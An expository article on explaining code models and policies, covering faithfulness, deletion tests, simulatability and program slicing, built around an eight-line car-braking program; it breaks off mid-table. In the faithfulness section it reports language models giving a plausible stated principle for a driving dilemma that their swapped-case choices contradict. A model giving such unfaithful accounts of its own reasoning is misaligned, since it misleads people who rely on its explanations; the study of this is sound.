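# Program slices, natural-language summaries and attention maps as explanations of code models and policies

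## What is being explained, and how an explanation is judged

A code model is a neural network that reads or writes program code. A policy is a rule that maps what an agent observes to what it does. The agent may be a robot, a vehicle or software. People who depend on these systems often want to know why a system produced a particular line of code or action, and several techniques offer explanations. Program slicing reduces a program to the parts that can affect a chosen result. Natural-language summaries describe code or behaviour in ordinary sentences. Attention maps show some of the numbers a network uses to combine the parts of its input. Any of these explanations can be accurate without being convincing, or the reverse.

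### Code models and policies

Most current code models are language models built on the transformer, a network design in which the computation at each position in a text draws on other positions. *Towards Transparent AI* (Palikhe, Wang and colleagues, 2025) divides these models by architecture. Encoder-only models such as BERT read a whole text in both directions and suit comprehension tasks. Decoder-only models such as GPT-4 write text one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time, and each token depends on those before it. Encoder-decoder models such as T5 have one part that reads the input and another that writes the output. The difference matters for explanation because a network that classifies a function as buggy or sound makes one prediction, while a network that writes a function of forty tokens makes forty, each of which depends on the text so far in its own way.

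The term "policy" comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and reward. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) defines a policy as a function π of the state s of the environment. A deterministic policy assigns each state one action, π(s) = a, and a stochastic policy assigns a probability to every action, π(a|s). The agent often receives only partial information about the state, called an observation.

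Under this definition, the function may be a neural network, whose behaviour depends on many learned weights that nobody can read as instructions, or a programmatic policy, which is readable program code. Programmatic policies are rare in the research literature. In a review of more than 250 papers, Saulières counts three works that learn a program directly and five that fit a program to imitate an existing opaque policy.

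A language model that acts through tools is also a policy, so a coding agent is both a code model and a policy. The model receives a task as text and writes a command, such as one to open a file or run tests. Surrounding software executes the command and appends the result to the text, and the model writes its next command. The observation is this growing transcript, and the action is the text the model writes, which may itself be a program.

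### A driving policy in eight lines

The following programmatic policy decides whether a car should brake.

```
1  def act(dist, speed, battery, light):
2      reserve = battery * 2
3      margin = dist - 2 * speed
4      if light == "red":
5          margin = margin - 5
6      if margin < 0:
7          return "brake"
8      return "go"
```

The inputs are the distance to whatever is ahead, the speed and the battery charge, all in arbitrary units, and the colour of the traffic light. With a distance of 20, a speed of 8, a charge of 90 and a red light, line 3 gives a margin of 20 − 16 = 4, line 5 lowers it to −1, and the car brakes. If the light is green instead, the margin stays at 4 and the car goes. Line 2 computes a reserve of 180 in both cases, but no later line uses it.

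A slice computed for the returned action would drop line 2 and keep the lines that can affect braking. A summary would say that the car brakes when the distance is less than twice the speed, or less than twice the speed plus five at a red light. An attention map doesn't apply to these eight lines themselves, but if a transformer wrote them or drove the car in their place, the map would show how much weight each input position received in the network's computation at another position.

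### Program, network and run

If a code model wrote the function, an explanation may concern the program, the network that wrote it, or a single run, which is the recorded sequence of observations, actions and tool results on one task.

In this program, the battery charge never affects the action. This holds for every input, and anyone can check it by reading the code, but it does not explain why the network wrote line 2. The request may have mentioned an energy reserve, or similar functions in the training data may have contained such a line. Conversely, an exact account of why the network wrote the number 5 (copied, say, from a comment in the request) does not show whether subtracting 5 ever changes what the car does.

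Similarly, what is true of one run may not be true of the program. In the run with the green light, line 5 did not execute, so the subtraction did not affect the outcome. A reader who applied this to the whole program would conclude that the colour of the light is irrelevant, and would be wrong about the same car at the same distance once the light turned red. Saulières makes a related distinction for policies, sorting explanations by whether they explain the whole policy, a particular sequence of interactions, or a single action in a given situation.

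A program is least reliable as an explanation of a network when it merely imitates the network. Suppose that a neural network drives the car and engineers fit the eight lines to its recorded decisions, with agreement in 98 cases of 100. The battery is still irrelevant to the program, but the network may have braked in the other two cases because the charge was low. Even perfect agreement would not show that the program and the network reach their decisions in the same way. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, find that much work in the field assumes that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. This assumption does not hold in general, even for ordinary software, because two sorting programs can return identical lists by entirely different steps.

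### Faithful and plausible

Jacovi and Goldberg also separate two qualities that earlier work had often conflated. An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output, and plausible if people find it convincing. Suppose the driving policy returns "go" at a distance of 50 under a green light, and someone explains that the road was clear and the battery well charged. The explanation is plausible, since drivers of electric cars do consider their charge. But the part about the battery is unfaithful, because the charge doesn't affect the policy's decision.

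The error is easy to find with eight lines of code, but not with a neural network. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's language model GPT-5.2 a driving dilemma in which continuing straight would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. The model chose to continue, and explained that with equal numbers it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, the model chose to swerve. The stated principle cannot account for both choices, although it sounds reasonable. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question.

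Jacovi and Goldberg regard this combination as potentially the worst case. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. A convincing but false explanation then has legal consequences.

They argue that asking people to rate explanations does not help to judge faithfulness, because anyone able to recognise a faithful explanation would already understand the model and would not need one. Measuring whether explanations improve people's work does not help either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with the nicer-looking highlights and would perform better, although the highlights bear no relation to how the model decides. *Enhancing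 Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) accordingly treats utility, meaning how much an explanation helps a user with a concrete goal, as separate from the other two qualities.

Faithfulness is also a matter of degree. An explanation shorter than the computation it describes must lose information, so a critic can always find an input on which the two differ. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore propose assessing how faithful a method is for a given model, task or region of inputs, instead of treating one counterexample as a refutation.

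### Deletion and retention

Many explanations take the form of an attribution, a score for how much each part of the input contributed to the output. Researchers test an attribution by intervention: they change the input deliberately and observe whether the output changes. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets, state two measures that have since become standard. Let m(x)ⱼ be the probability that model m gives to its predicted class j on input x, and let r be the part of the input that the explanation marks as important. Then

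$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = m(x)_j - m(r)_j$$

where x ∖ r is the input with the marked part deleted. Comprehensiveness should be high, since the model ought to lose confidence without the evidence it relied on. Sufficiency, despite its name, should be low, since the marked part alone ought to support nearly the same confidence.

Suppose a neural network replaces the driving program and gives "brake" a probability of 0.90 at the red light. Two competing explanations might score as follows, using invented figures.

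| Inputs marked important | "Brake" without them | Comprehensiveness | "Brake" with only them | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| speed, light | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| battery | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.35 | 0.55 |

The first explanation does better on both measures. When an explanation ranks all tokens instead of selecting a few, DeYoung and colleagues delete the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent in turn and average the results.

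Their own data include a case where the more plausible explanations scored lower on faithfulness. On film reviews, they compared attention weights with LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's predictions on altered copies of the input. Attention agreed better with the passages that human annotators had highlighted (0.417 against 0.280, where 1 is perfect), but LIME scored higher on comprehensiveness, a measure of faithfulness (0.187 against 0.129).

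The two measures work best when the parts of an input contribute independently, which they often do not. For example, given a distance of 10, a speed of 8 and a red light, the driving program brakes with a margin of −11. It still brakes if only the light is changed to green or only the speed is halved, but it goes if both are changed. Neither the light nor the speed would appear important in a test that changes one input at a time.

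The amount of text deleted also matters. Some newer tests delete words at random, keeping each word with a probability equal to its attribution score. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, point out that this rewards methods that assign high scores. Scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 keep two words of three on average, while scores of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1 keep about one, although both sets rank the words identically. They correct for this by raising every score to a power α, chosen so that all methods keep the same expected share of the text.

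### Inputs outside the training data

A more basic objection is that a model needs a value for every input, so deleting an input means replacing it, and the result can depend on the value chosen. In the driving program at distance 20 and speed 8 with a red light, replacing the speed with 0 gives a margin of 15 and changes the action to "go", which makes speed look decisive. Replacing it with 10, which might be the average speed, gives a margin of −5 and the car still brakes, which makes speed look irrelevant. The program treats a blank light colour as "not red", so deleting the colour has the same effect as turning the light green.

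In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) show that the choice of replacement changes how attribution methods rank under the deletion test. They scored more than 15 methods on over 2,000 photographs for one image classifier, using zeros, averages, noise, shuffled pixels and other replacements. The effect appears even in a linear model, where the output is a sum of terms wᵢxᵢ plus a constant. Setting xᵢ to zero changes the output by wᵢxᵢ, so the test favours methods that rank inputs by that product. Adding random noise to xᵢ changes the output by wᵢ times the noise, so the test favours methods that rank inputs by the weight alone. The paper also reports a trade-off among existing replacements, in which those that were effective at removing information produced images unlike anything in the training data.

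A program handles an unusual input exactly as its text prescribes, but a neural network has to extrapolate when an altered input is unlike its training data. The altered input may even be impossible. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) gives the example of a model with three inputs, the last of which is always the product of the other two. Changing only one of them creates a combination that could not occur in real data.

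Critics had argued that when part of an input is replaced, one cannot tell whether the model's confidence fell because information was missing or because the input was odd. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, consider this argument too weak, since for one fixed model the replacement clearly caused the drop. They object instead that the score no longer reflects what the model learned from data, as readers expect it to. They imagine a network that classifies single words as positive or negative, and an explanation that replaces the word with a special mask token that never occurred in training. Every explanation then relies on the network's output for the mask, and that output depends largely on the random starting weights and the designer's settings.

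They propose training the network on cut inputs as well, by adding to each batch a copy of every example with most of its tokens removed at random. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points over six datasets and changed the explanation scores considerably. On a dataset of yes-or-no questions, the comprehensiveness of the best explanation found by random search fell from about 56 points to 32. Part of the original score seems to have come from how unusual the cut inputs were. The size of the gap doesn't measure that effect alone, though, because the retrained network is a different network.

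In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) build the same idea into a definition. They call an attribution faithful if it predicts the effect of an intervention within a stated tolerance, and if the model's training covered the kind of altered input that the intervention creates. Their own model, Steerling-8B, meets the second condition for masked words because it learned by filling in masked text. The definition suits the developers' own design, but it also identifies a weakness of deletion tests on ordinary networks, which were not trained on inputs with words deleted.

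### Predicting the output on changed inputs

Another family of tests avoids blanks and asks whether an explanation helps an observer to predict what the system will do on a different, realistic input. It also suits explanations in sentences, which mark no part of the input for deletion. Mayne and colleagues let a second model, the predictor, see a question, the first model's answer and a related question, and guess the answer to the latter, once without the explanation and once with it. They then compute the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

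$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

NSG stands for normalized simulatability gain. If the predictor's accuracy rises from 0.80 to 0.86, the gain is 0.06 out of a possible 0.20, or 30 per cent. A negative value means the explanation made the predictor less accurate. The related questions came from real datasets on health, business and ethics, and they differed from the originals in at most two features, which kept them close to natural data.

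Language models' explanations of their own answers yielded gains of 11 to 37 per cent across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions. These explanations helped more than those written by other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. But 5 to 15 per cent of the explanations, including the one for the driving dilemma, led all five predictors to guess wrong.

Later results are less favourable. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) applied the test to unusual behaviours and mistakes on open-ended prompts. Explanations from two ordinary models did not help any of the five predictors. Training the models to explain themselves helped the weak predictors but hurt the strong ones, because the trained models made confident, specific claims that were often wrong. The positive finding may therefore hold mainly for choices between two answers over a short list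 of features. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) also notes that a language model used as the predictor can make its prediction without using the explanation. Comparing accuracy with and without the explanation partly guards against this by subtracting what the predictor could have guessed anyway.

For a neural network, no test of an explanation can be checked against an observable ground truth. Sun trained models to score well on one measure of the faithfulness of step-by-step reasoning and found that the gains did not consistently carry over to other measures. A claim that an explanation is faithful is therefore incomplete without the test used to judge it. Explanations of programs are easier to check, since anyone who doubts that the battery is irrelevant to the eight lines above can delete line 2 and run them again.

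## Program slices: definition, algorithm and limits

Deleting line 2 of the driving policy and running the rest shows that the battery is irrelevant for the inputs tested. Program slicing settles the question for all inputs because it traces through the program's text which statements can affect a chosen value. According to the computer scientist Mark Weiser in *Program Slicing* (1981), experienced programmers already abstract from a program by picking one part of its behaviour and setting aside the code that plays no role in it. Weiser turned this habit into a formal technique.

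### Weiser's definition

To request a slice, one specifies a slicing criterion (i, V), where i is a statement and V is a set of variables. For the driving policy, it helps to treat each return statement as an assignment to a variable called action, followed by a jump to the end of the function. The criterion is then the value of action at the end.

Weiser (1984), in a journal article also called *Program Slicing*, defines a slice by its behaviour. Tracing an execution gives a state trajectory, T, which is a list of pairs, each holding a statement and the values of all variables just before that statement executes. The criterion determines a projection of T that keeps only the pairs for statement i and, within them, only the values of the variables in V. This gives the series of values that the chosen variables take at the chosen point.

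A slice of a program P is any executable program that results from deleting zero or more statements of P and that satisfies, for every input on which P halts,

$$\text{Proj}_{(i,V)}(T) = \text{Proj}_{(i',V)}(T')$$

where T is the trajectory of P on that input and T′ is the trajectory of the slice, which must halt too. The statement i′ is i itself or, if the slice omits i, the nearest later statement that the slice retains.

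Every program is a slice of itself under this definition, because deleting nothing is allowed. Smaller slices usually exist, often several for one criterion. The definition gives no method for finding a slice.

### Searching the dependence graph

Horwitz, Reps and Binkley (1990), in *Interprocedural Slicing Using Dependence Graphs*, represent a program as a graph of data and control dependences between statements. A statement has a data dependence on an earlier one if it uses a variable that the earlier one assigns, and execution can pass between them without reassigning that variable. A statement has a control dependence on a test if the test's outcome decides whether the statement executes.

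The driving policy has these dependences:

| Line | Data dependence on | Control dependence on |
|---|---|---|
| 2: reserve = battery * 2 | battery | none |
| 3: margin = dist - 2 * speed | dist, speed | none |
| 4: if light == "red" | light | none |
| 5: margin = margin - 5 | line 3 | line 4 |
| 6: if margin < 0 | lines 3 and 5 | none |
| 7: return "brake" | none | line 6 |
| 8: return "go" | none | line 6 |

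Line 6 depends on lines 3 and 5, because either may be the last assignment to margin. Line 8 depends on line 6, although it is not indented under the test, because line 7 exits the function when the test succeeds, so line 8 executes only when the test fails. The small language that Horwitz and colleagues treat has no such jumps, so the nesting of the code gives the control dependences directly.

The program dependence graph has a node for each statement and test and an arrow for each dependence. A backward slice consists of every node reached by following dependences back from the criterion. In the driving policy, the search starts from lines 7 and 8, which set the action. Both depend on line 6, which depends on lines 3 and 5, and line 5 depends on line 4. The slice therefore contains lines 3 to 8 and the inputs dist, speed and light. It omits line 2, the only line that uses the battery,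 because no line in the slice depends on it. The search time grows in proportion to the size of the graph.

Weiser's own algorithm reaches the same result without a graph, by working backwards through the program with a set of relevant variables. Just before line 6, the set contains only margin. Line 5 assigns margin, so the algorithm adds that line to the slice, along with the test on line 4 that controls it. Adding the test makes light relevant. Line 3 also assigns margin, so the algorithm adds it to the slice and replaces margin in the set with dist and speed. It skips line 2 because that line assigns reserve, which is not in the set.

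Procedure calls make the search harder. Suppose lines 2 and 3 both called a helper function, double(x), to do their multiplication. Weiser's method enters the helper from line 3 and then continues to every place that calls it, including line 2, so it unnecessarily adds the battery to the slice. Horwitz and colleagues demonstrate the problem on a program that adds the integers from 1 to 10. For the slice of the loop counter, Weiser's algorithm returns the entire program, including the code that keeps the running total, which cannot affect the counter. They fix this with a larger graph that covers all procedures and has extra arrows for the overall effect of each call. The search can follow one of these arrows past a call without continuing to the procedure's other callers.

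Following the arrows in the opposite direction gives a forward slice, the set of statements that a given value can affect. The forward slice for the light contains lines 4 to 8, and the one for the battery contains only line 2. Binkley and Gallagher note in their survey of the field that Weiser's original construction is now called an executable backward static slice. "Static" means that the slicer uses the program text without any particular input.

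### What membership in a slice means

A static slice is sound if it leaves out nothing that could affect the chosen value. Since line 2 lies outside a sound slice for the action, the battery charge cannot change the action, whatever values the other inputs take. Tests that change one input at a time cannot establish this, because they can miss inputs that have an effect only in combination, such as the speed and the light in the earlier example, both of which the slice keeps.

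A line's membership in the slice means much less. If line 5 subtracted 0 instead of 5, the dependences would be the same and an ordinary slicer would still keep lines 4 and 5, although the light could no longer affect anything. The slice also doesn't distinguish a subtraction of 5 from one of 500, or explain why a red light should reduce the margin. It only narrows the search to the lines that must contain the explanation.

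The guarantee also applies only to inputs on which the original program halts, because Weiser's definition covers no others. If line 2 were a loop that never ended when the charge was low, the slice would return an action in cases where the original returned nothing. An error that stops the program has a similar effect. If line 2 read reserve = 100 / battery, a charge of zero would end the function before it chose an action, but a slicer that models only assignments and tests would still drop the line. So the guarantee is only that, if the policy returns an action, the battery cannot affect which one.

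### Why slices come out larger than necessary

No algorithm can find the smallest slice of every program. Weiser proves this with a five-line example, and the argument carries over to the driving policy. Just before line 5, inside the red-light branch, we can insert an arbitrary computation that does not touch the margin. If the computation finishes, line 5 can affect the action, so it must be in the slice. If it never finishes, the policy halts only under other lights, and the smallest slice leaves line 5 out. An algorithm that always found the smallest slice would therefore determine whether an arbitrary computation finishes. This is the halting problem, which no algorithm can solve.

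Practical slicers therefore keep a statement whenever they cannot rule out its influence. They also keep some unnecessary statements for reasons unrelated to halting. Weiser gives an example of a loop in which an assignment can reach the output only along an execution path that overwrites its effect. The algorithm still keeps the assignment, though he regards such cases as anomalies.

Weiser took 19 compilers written by students, each with 500 to 900 executable statements, and computed a slice for every statement that wrote output. He merged slices that differed by fewer than 30 statements. The merged slices contained 44 per cent of their program on average, with a median of 40 per cent and a maximum of 97 per cent. Merging inflates these figures a little, and student compilers are a narrow sample, in which most parts depend on most others. Still, a reader who wants to know which code affects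 one output may have to examine nearly half the program even with a slice. The compilers also averaged about nine statements that belonged to no slice. Most were empty subroutines or loops that computed statistics and never wrote them out, like the unused reserve on line 2.

### Slices of a single execution

Someone looking for a fault usually starts from a particular failure. Agrawal and Horgan (1990), in *Dynamic Program Slicing*, imagine a friend who reports that a program printed a wrong value. Anyone would first ask for the input that caused it, but a static slice does not use that input.

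A dynamic slice is computed for a particular input and has to reproduce the chosen values only on that input. Korel and Laski's *Dynamic Program Slicing* (1988) extends the slicing criterion to three parts: the input x, a statement at a particular position in the execution, and the set of variables. The position is necessary because a loop may execute the same statement many times with different values. In Agrawal and Horgan's later paper of the same title, the slice consists of the statements that actually affected the value in that execution. Their first example has three branches that each assign a variable Y. The static slice for Y contains six statements, and the dynamic slice for the input −1 contains three.

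Loops make the computation harder. The simplest method in Agrawal and Horgan's paper marks the statements that executed and searches the ordinary dependence graph among them. A more precise method marks only the dependences that arose, but it can still include too much. If a loop takes one branch on its first pass and the other on its second, both branches enter the slice because both dependences arose, even when the final value came only from the second. An exact slice requires a graph with a separate node for each time a statement executes, so the graph grows with the length of the execution. In *Cost Effective Dynamic Program Slicing*, Zhang and Gupta report that such graphs can easily exhaust a computer's memory on realistic executions, and they propose a compact representation.

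The driving policy has no loops, so its dynamic slices are easy to compute by hand. With a distance of 8, a speed of 2 and a green light, line 3 sets the margin to 8 − 4 = 4, the tests on lines 4 and 6 fail, and line 8 returns "go". Tracing back from line 8 leads to line 6 and then to line 3, the last assignment to margin, so the dynamic slice contains lines 3, 6 and 8. Line 4 also executed, but the slice omits it because no executed statement depended on it.

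But a red light would have lowered the margin to −1 and made the car brake. The dynamic slice covers only this run, so it omits a line that would have affected the result if the light had been red.

The omission can hide a fault. Suppose the light sensor reports "RED" in capitals. The comparison on line 4 fails, so line 5 does not execute and the car drives on at a red light. The dynamic slice for this wrong action again contains only lines 3, 6 and 8, so it omits the faulty comparison. Agrawal and Horgan say in a footnote that the fault may be something missing from the slice, which a programmer can notice only after seeing the slice.

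Relevant slicing adds the missing line by including potential dependences as well as those that arose in the execution. The use of a variable potentially depends on an earlier test if the opposite outcome could have led to a new assignment to that variable before the use. Line 6 uses margin, and a different outcome on line 4 would have led to line 5, which assigns margin. Line 6 therefore potentially depends on line 4, and the relevant slice contains lines 3, 4, 6 and 8 together with the light.

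The slicer must use the program text to find the assignments on a branch that did not execute, so relevant slices share some of the imprecision of static slices. A potential dependence also does not show that taking the other branch would have changed the result. At a distance of 50 and a speed of 2, a red light lowers the margin only from 46 to 41 and the car goes whether or not the light is red, but the relevant slice still contains line 4.

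### Pointers, libraries and outside state

A slicer must determine which variables each statement reads and changes. For simple variables, this is clear from the program text. Arrays are harder, because a static slicer that cannot determine which element a statement changes has to treat the whole array as one variable. A dynamic slicer can treat each element as a separate variable, because the element's position is known during execution. Korel and Laski count this among the main advantages of dynamic slicing.

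Pointers cause a worse version of the same problem. If two names may refer to the same object in memory, an assignment through one can change the value read through the other. To stay sound, a slicer must keep every assignment that might do this, which makes the slice larger.

A slicer faces a similar choice with code outside the program. When the source of an external routine is unavailable, Weiser has the slicer assume the worst, that the routine uses and changes every external variable it could reach. If the driving policy called such a routine between lines 3 and 6 and the margin were an external variable, the slicer would have to assume that almost anything might affect the action. A call to a neural network is an extreme case, since the network has no ordinary statements to search, and slicing one requires other definitions. Files, clocks and other programs are outside the program's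 text. If line 2 wrote the reserve to a file and a second program used the file to set the car's speed, the battery would affect later actions, but no slice of these eight lines would include the whole route.

In *LLM as an Execution Estimator*, Pei, Wang and colleagues (2025) give a short Java example that combines several of these problems. The program puts a text buffer into a list, retrieves it under a second name, and uses that name to append a wrong character, which it later reads through the list. The change happens inside library code, which a slicer usually doesn't record because recording it is slow and sometimes impossible. The faulty line also runs only at certain clock times, so rerunning the program may not reproduce the failure.

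The slicing tool RecovSlicing records the execution of the application's own code and has a language model estimate what happened in the rest, including which names refer to the same object. To guide the model, it generates tiny programs that use the same library calls, records them in full, and supplies the recordings as examples. On three benchmarks with 8,300 data dependences in total, it reached accuracies of 80.3, 91.1 and 98.3 per cent, compared with 39.0, 82.0 and 59.9 per cent for the best competing slicers. However, a wrong estimate can remove a real dependence from the slice, and about one in five answers was wrong on the hardest benchmark.

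### Whether slices help people find faults

The original case for slicing as a debugging aid rests on Weiser's earlier finding that experienced programmers slice mentally while they debug, going by an informal definition of a slice. This supports the idea that slices match how programmers think about code. It does not establish that programmers find faults faster with a computed slice than without one, and the computed slice may well be larger than the one the programmer had in mind.

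Weiser's definition allows a static slice to omit the statement at which the programmer asked the question. Korel and Laski report that, in their experience, programmers could get lost without that statement, particularly inside a loop. Their dynamic slices always include it. Agrawal and Horgan's example of a friend with a faulty program is persuasive, but it is a thought experiment.

Slicing has a more measurable benefit in automated fault finding. When Pei and colleagues added their slicer to a tool that locates the cause of newly introduced faults, the tool located 16 per cent more of them. This comparison measures how useful accurate dependences are to another program. It involved no programmers, so it doesn't show how much a slice helps a person who has to read it.

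### Language models as slicers

Conventional slicers need code that parses, and often code that compiles. Much of the code discussed in online forums does neither. He, Wang and Chen (2025) give this as a reason to have a language model predict the slice directly in *SLICET5*. The model takes the code, a variable and a line number as input, and outputs the statements it predicts belong to the slice.

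General-purpose language models did poorly when prompted to slice programs. In *Program Slicing in the Era of Large Language Models*, Shahandashti, Mohajer and colleagues (2024) tested four models on 100 Java solutions to programming puzzles. The best, OpenAI's GPT-4o, found 60.84 per cent of the dependences in static slices when its prompt included a worked example with reasoning steps. It produced the exact slice in 7.33 per cent of cases. No model produced a dynamic slice that exactly matched the reference.

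The researchers then examined 92 imperfect static slices from GPT-4o by hand. They attributed 39 to complex control flow such as nested loops, and 78 involved mistakes at variable declarations and assignments. In one typical error, GPT-4o kept the first branch of a conditional but omitted the second, although both assigned the variable in question. Another of their examples is unconvincing. A loop adds to a variable, sum, on one line and to a queue on the next, and they count it as an error if the slice for the queue omits the line about sum. Nothing in the printed lines makes the queue depend on sum, so unless other code connects the two, the shorter slice would be right by Weiser's definition.

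Training a small model specifically for slicing works much better. SLICET5 starts from CodeT5+, an encoder-decoder code model, and adds a copying mechanism. For each output token, the model computes a probability p of choosing from its general vocabulary and 1 − p of copying from the input, with attention weights determining which input token is copied. Copying helps with rare names. Without it, a fine-tuned model replaced the identifier codepoint with keta, which appeared nowhere in the program.

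A successor, *SLICEFORMER* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), changes the training instead. Before training on slices, the model trains on about a million functions. In one exercise, it has to rewrite a function with independent statements swapped. Lines 2 and 3 of the driving policy could change places, for example, because neither uses what the other assigns. In another, it has to restore the hidden places where a variable's value comes from and goes to. It then learns slicing from about 31,000 Java and 24,000 Python examples, for which conventional slicers supplied the correct answers.

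Both systems also restrict what the model can write. A lexical constraint gives zero probability to any token not in the input. It would still allow a nonsensical statement made of permitted tokens, such as one fine-tuned model's long multiplication that repeated the same few variables. A syntactic constraint therefore compares the structure of the partial slice with that of the original program. Adding a correct statement should make the two more similar, so the system abandons any candidate whose similarity falls.

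He and colleagues report the following results, in per cent, for SLICEFORMER and some alternatives. NS-Slicer is an earlier system that classifies each statement separately as inside or outside the slice.

| Slicer | Java: exact slices | Java: dependences found | Python: exact slices | Python: dependences found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, prompted to reason in steps | 14.00 | 60.27 | 13.00 | 56.94 |
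| NS-Slicer (best version) | 85.77 | 96.51 | 61.25 | 84.92 |
| CodeT5+, trained on slices only | 87.24 | 95.33 | 77.24 | 87.53 |
| SLICEFORMER | 92.20 | 98.78 | 83.15 | 90.85 |

GPT-5 dates from 2025, and its scores are weak evidence of how the general-purpose models that have replaced it perform. The programs are also short, averaging about 19 lines in Java and 26 in Python.

A slice fails to match exactly if it contains even one unnecessary statement, as when a fine-tuned model kept two neighbouring assignments that did not affect the chosen value. Such a slice takes longer to read, but readers can still safely ignore everything outside it. The share of dependences found, as He and colleagues define it, falls only when the slice misses something, so a slicer that returned the whole program would score 100 per cent. This share is the relevant measure for the guarantee of soundness. SLICEFORMER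 missed about 1 per cent of dependences in Java and 9 per cent in Python.

### What remains of the guarantee

Suppose a language model slices the driving policy and omits lines 4 and 5. The remaining program runs without error and gives the right action whenever the light is green. It contains no invented code, and it would satisfy both constraints. A reader who trusted it as much as a conventional slice would conclude that the colour of the light is irrelevant.

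Invented statements are easier to detect than omissions, because a simple comparison with the original program finds them all. Shahandashti and colleagues mostly avoided invented statements by asking for line numbers instead of code. Running the slice and the original program on many inputs may expose an omission, but the two could still differ on untested inputs. Proving that nothing is missing requires the dependence analysis that the model was supposed to replace.

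A benchmark score shows only how often a slicer was right, without the guarantee, and that rate may not hold for other code. In He and colleagues' evaluation, NS-Slicer matched 85.77 per cent of Java slices exactly. On the puzzle solutions that Shahandashti and colleagues used, it matched none, and the share of dependences it found fell to about 60 per cent at best. Shahandashti and colleagues suggest that the different programs and the way they prepared the code may both have contributed.

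For code that parses, the guarantee can be kept if the model works within a conventional slice. The conventional slicer determines which lines are safe to ignore, and the model suggests which of the others to read first. A bad suggestion then wastes the reader's time but excludes nothing that matters. This does not work for incomplete code. If a fragment of the driving policy ended before line 6, the missing code might test the battery, and the reader could not rule that out from a slice of the fragment, however accurate.

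## Slicing networks, inputs and agent runs

A slicer can drop line 2 of the driving policy because no dependence connects the battery to the action. Few parts of a neural network are independent of the output in this way. In a fully connected layer, each unit computes a weighted sum of all the units in the previous layer, so it depends on all of them. A backward search from the output "brake" therefore reaches the whole last hidden layer, then the layer before it, and finally every input. The search ignores the size of the weights, so it keeps the battery input whether its weight is 0.0001 or 3.

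Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamic Slicing for Deep Neural Networks*, point out that a program statement either affects the slicing criterion or doesn't, whereas almost every neuron affects a network's output to some degree. An exact slice of a network is therefore sound but explains little, because it contains nearly the whole network. To get a smaller explanation, researchers slice a program that imitates the network, keep only the units with large effects, cut down the input, or trace the steps of an agent's run. Each of these methods weakens the guarantee that anything outside the slice cannot affect the result.

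### Slicing a program that imitates the policy

If engineers can fit a readable program to a neural policy, they can run a conventional slicer on that program. Saulières lists 34 works that fit an interpretable substitute to an opaque policy, and half of them use decision trees.

An early example is VIPER, which Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama published in 2018. The simplest way to fit a tree is to record the network's actions in many situations and train the tree on the recordings. But these cover only the situations that the network itself gets into. Once the tree acts slightly differently, it reaches situations for which it has no examples, and its errors accumulate. VIPER therefore lets the tree control the agent, collects the situations that arise, labels each with the action the network would have taken, and retrains the tree. It also gives more weight to situations where the choice matters.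 If Q(s, a) estimates the total future reward after action a in state s, the weight of s is

$$\max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

A disagreement carries a small penalty for the tree on an empty road, where braking and going may lead to similar rewards, but a large one in front of a pedestrian.

In the same year, Verma, Murali and colleagues proposed programmatically interpretable reinforcement learning, which produces a program instead of a tree. A person defines a small programming language for policies, and an algorithm searches it for a program whose actions are close to the network's.

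The form of the copy limits how closely it can match the network. Suppose a network has learned to brake under a green light whenever the distance is less than twice the speed. A program with arithmetic can express this rule exactly, but a tree that compares one input at a time with a fixed number has to approximate it in steps. For instance, the tree might brake below a distance of 15 at all speeds between 5 and 10. At a speed of 9 and a distance of 16, the network would then brake and the tree would not. More branches would shrink these errors but make the tree harder to read.

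A high rate of agreement can also hide a large difference in behaviour. If the copy matches the network on 98 per cent of decisions and the mismatches occur independently, the two will agree on every decision in a 50-decision drive only about 36 per cent of the time.

A slice of the copy is sound only for the copy. It is also likely to leave out inputs that matter only in rare cases, as the battery might, because a small tree has no room for them. The guarantee applies to the agent's behaviour only if the engineers replace the network with the copy, and they then have to accept any loss in performance.

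### Slicing a network by contribution

Zhang and colleagues' tool NNSlicer slices the network itself. Its slicing criterion is a set of inputs and a set of output neurons, and the slice contains the neurons and connections that contribute significantly to those outputs on those inputs. The slice is dynamic because it depends on particular inputs.

NNSlicer first runs the whole training set through the network and records the average value of each neuron. It then runs the chosen input and subtracts the average from each neuron's value. The difference, Δ, measures how unusually the neuron reacts to this input. Finally, it works backwards from the chosen outputs. For a neuron n that computes a weighted sum, the local contribution of the i-th neuron feeding into it is

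$$c_i = C_n \times \Delta y \times w_i\,\Delta x_i$$

where C_n is the contribution that n itself has already received, Δy is its difference from its average, wᵢ is the weight of the connection, and Δxᵢ is the feeding neuron's difference from its average.

Suppose that the output "brake" has a contribution of 1 and takes its input from three hidden neurons, with these invented values:

| Neuron | Weight | Average value | Value on this input | w × Δx | Local contribution |
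|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 12.4 |
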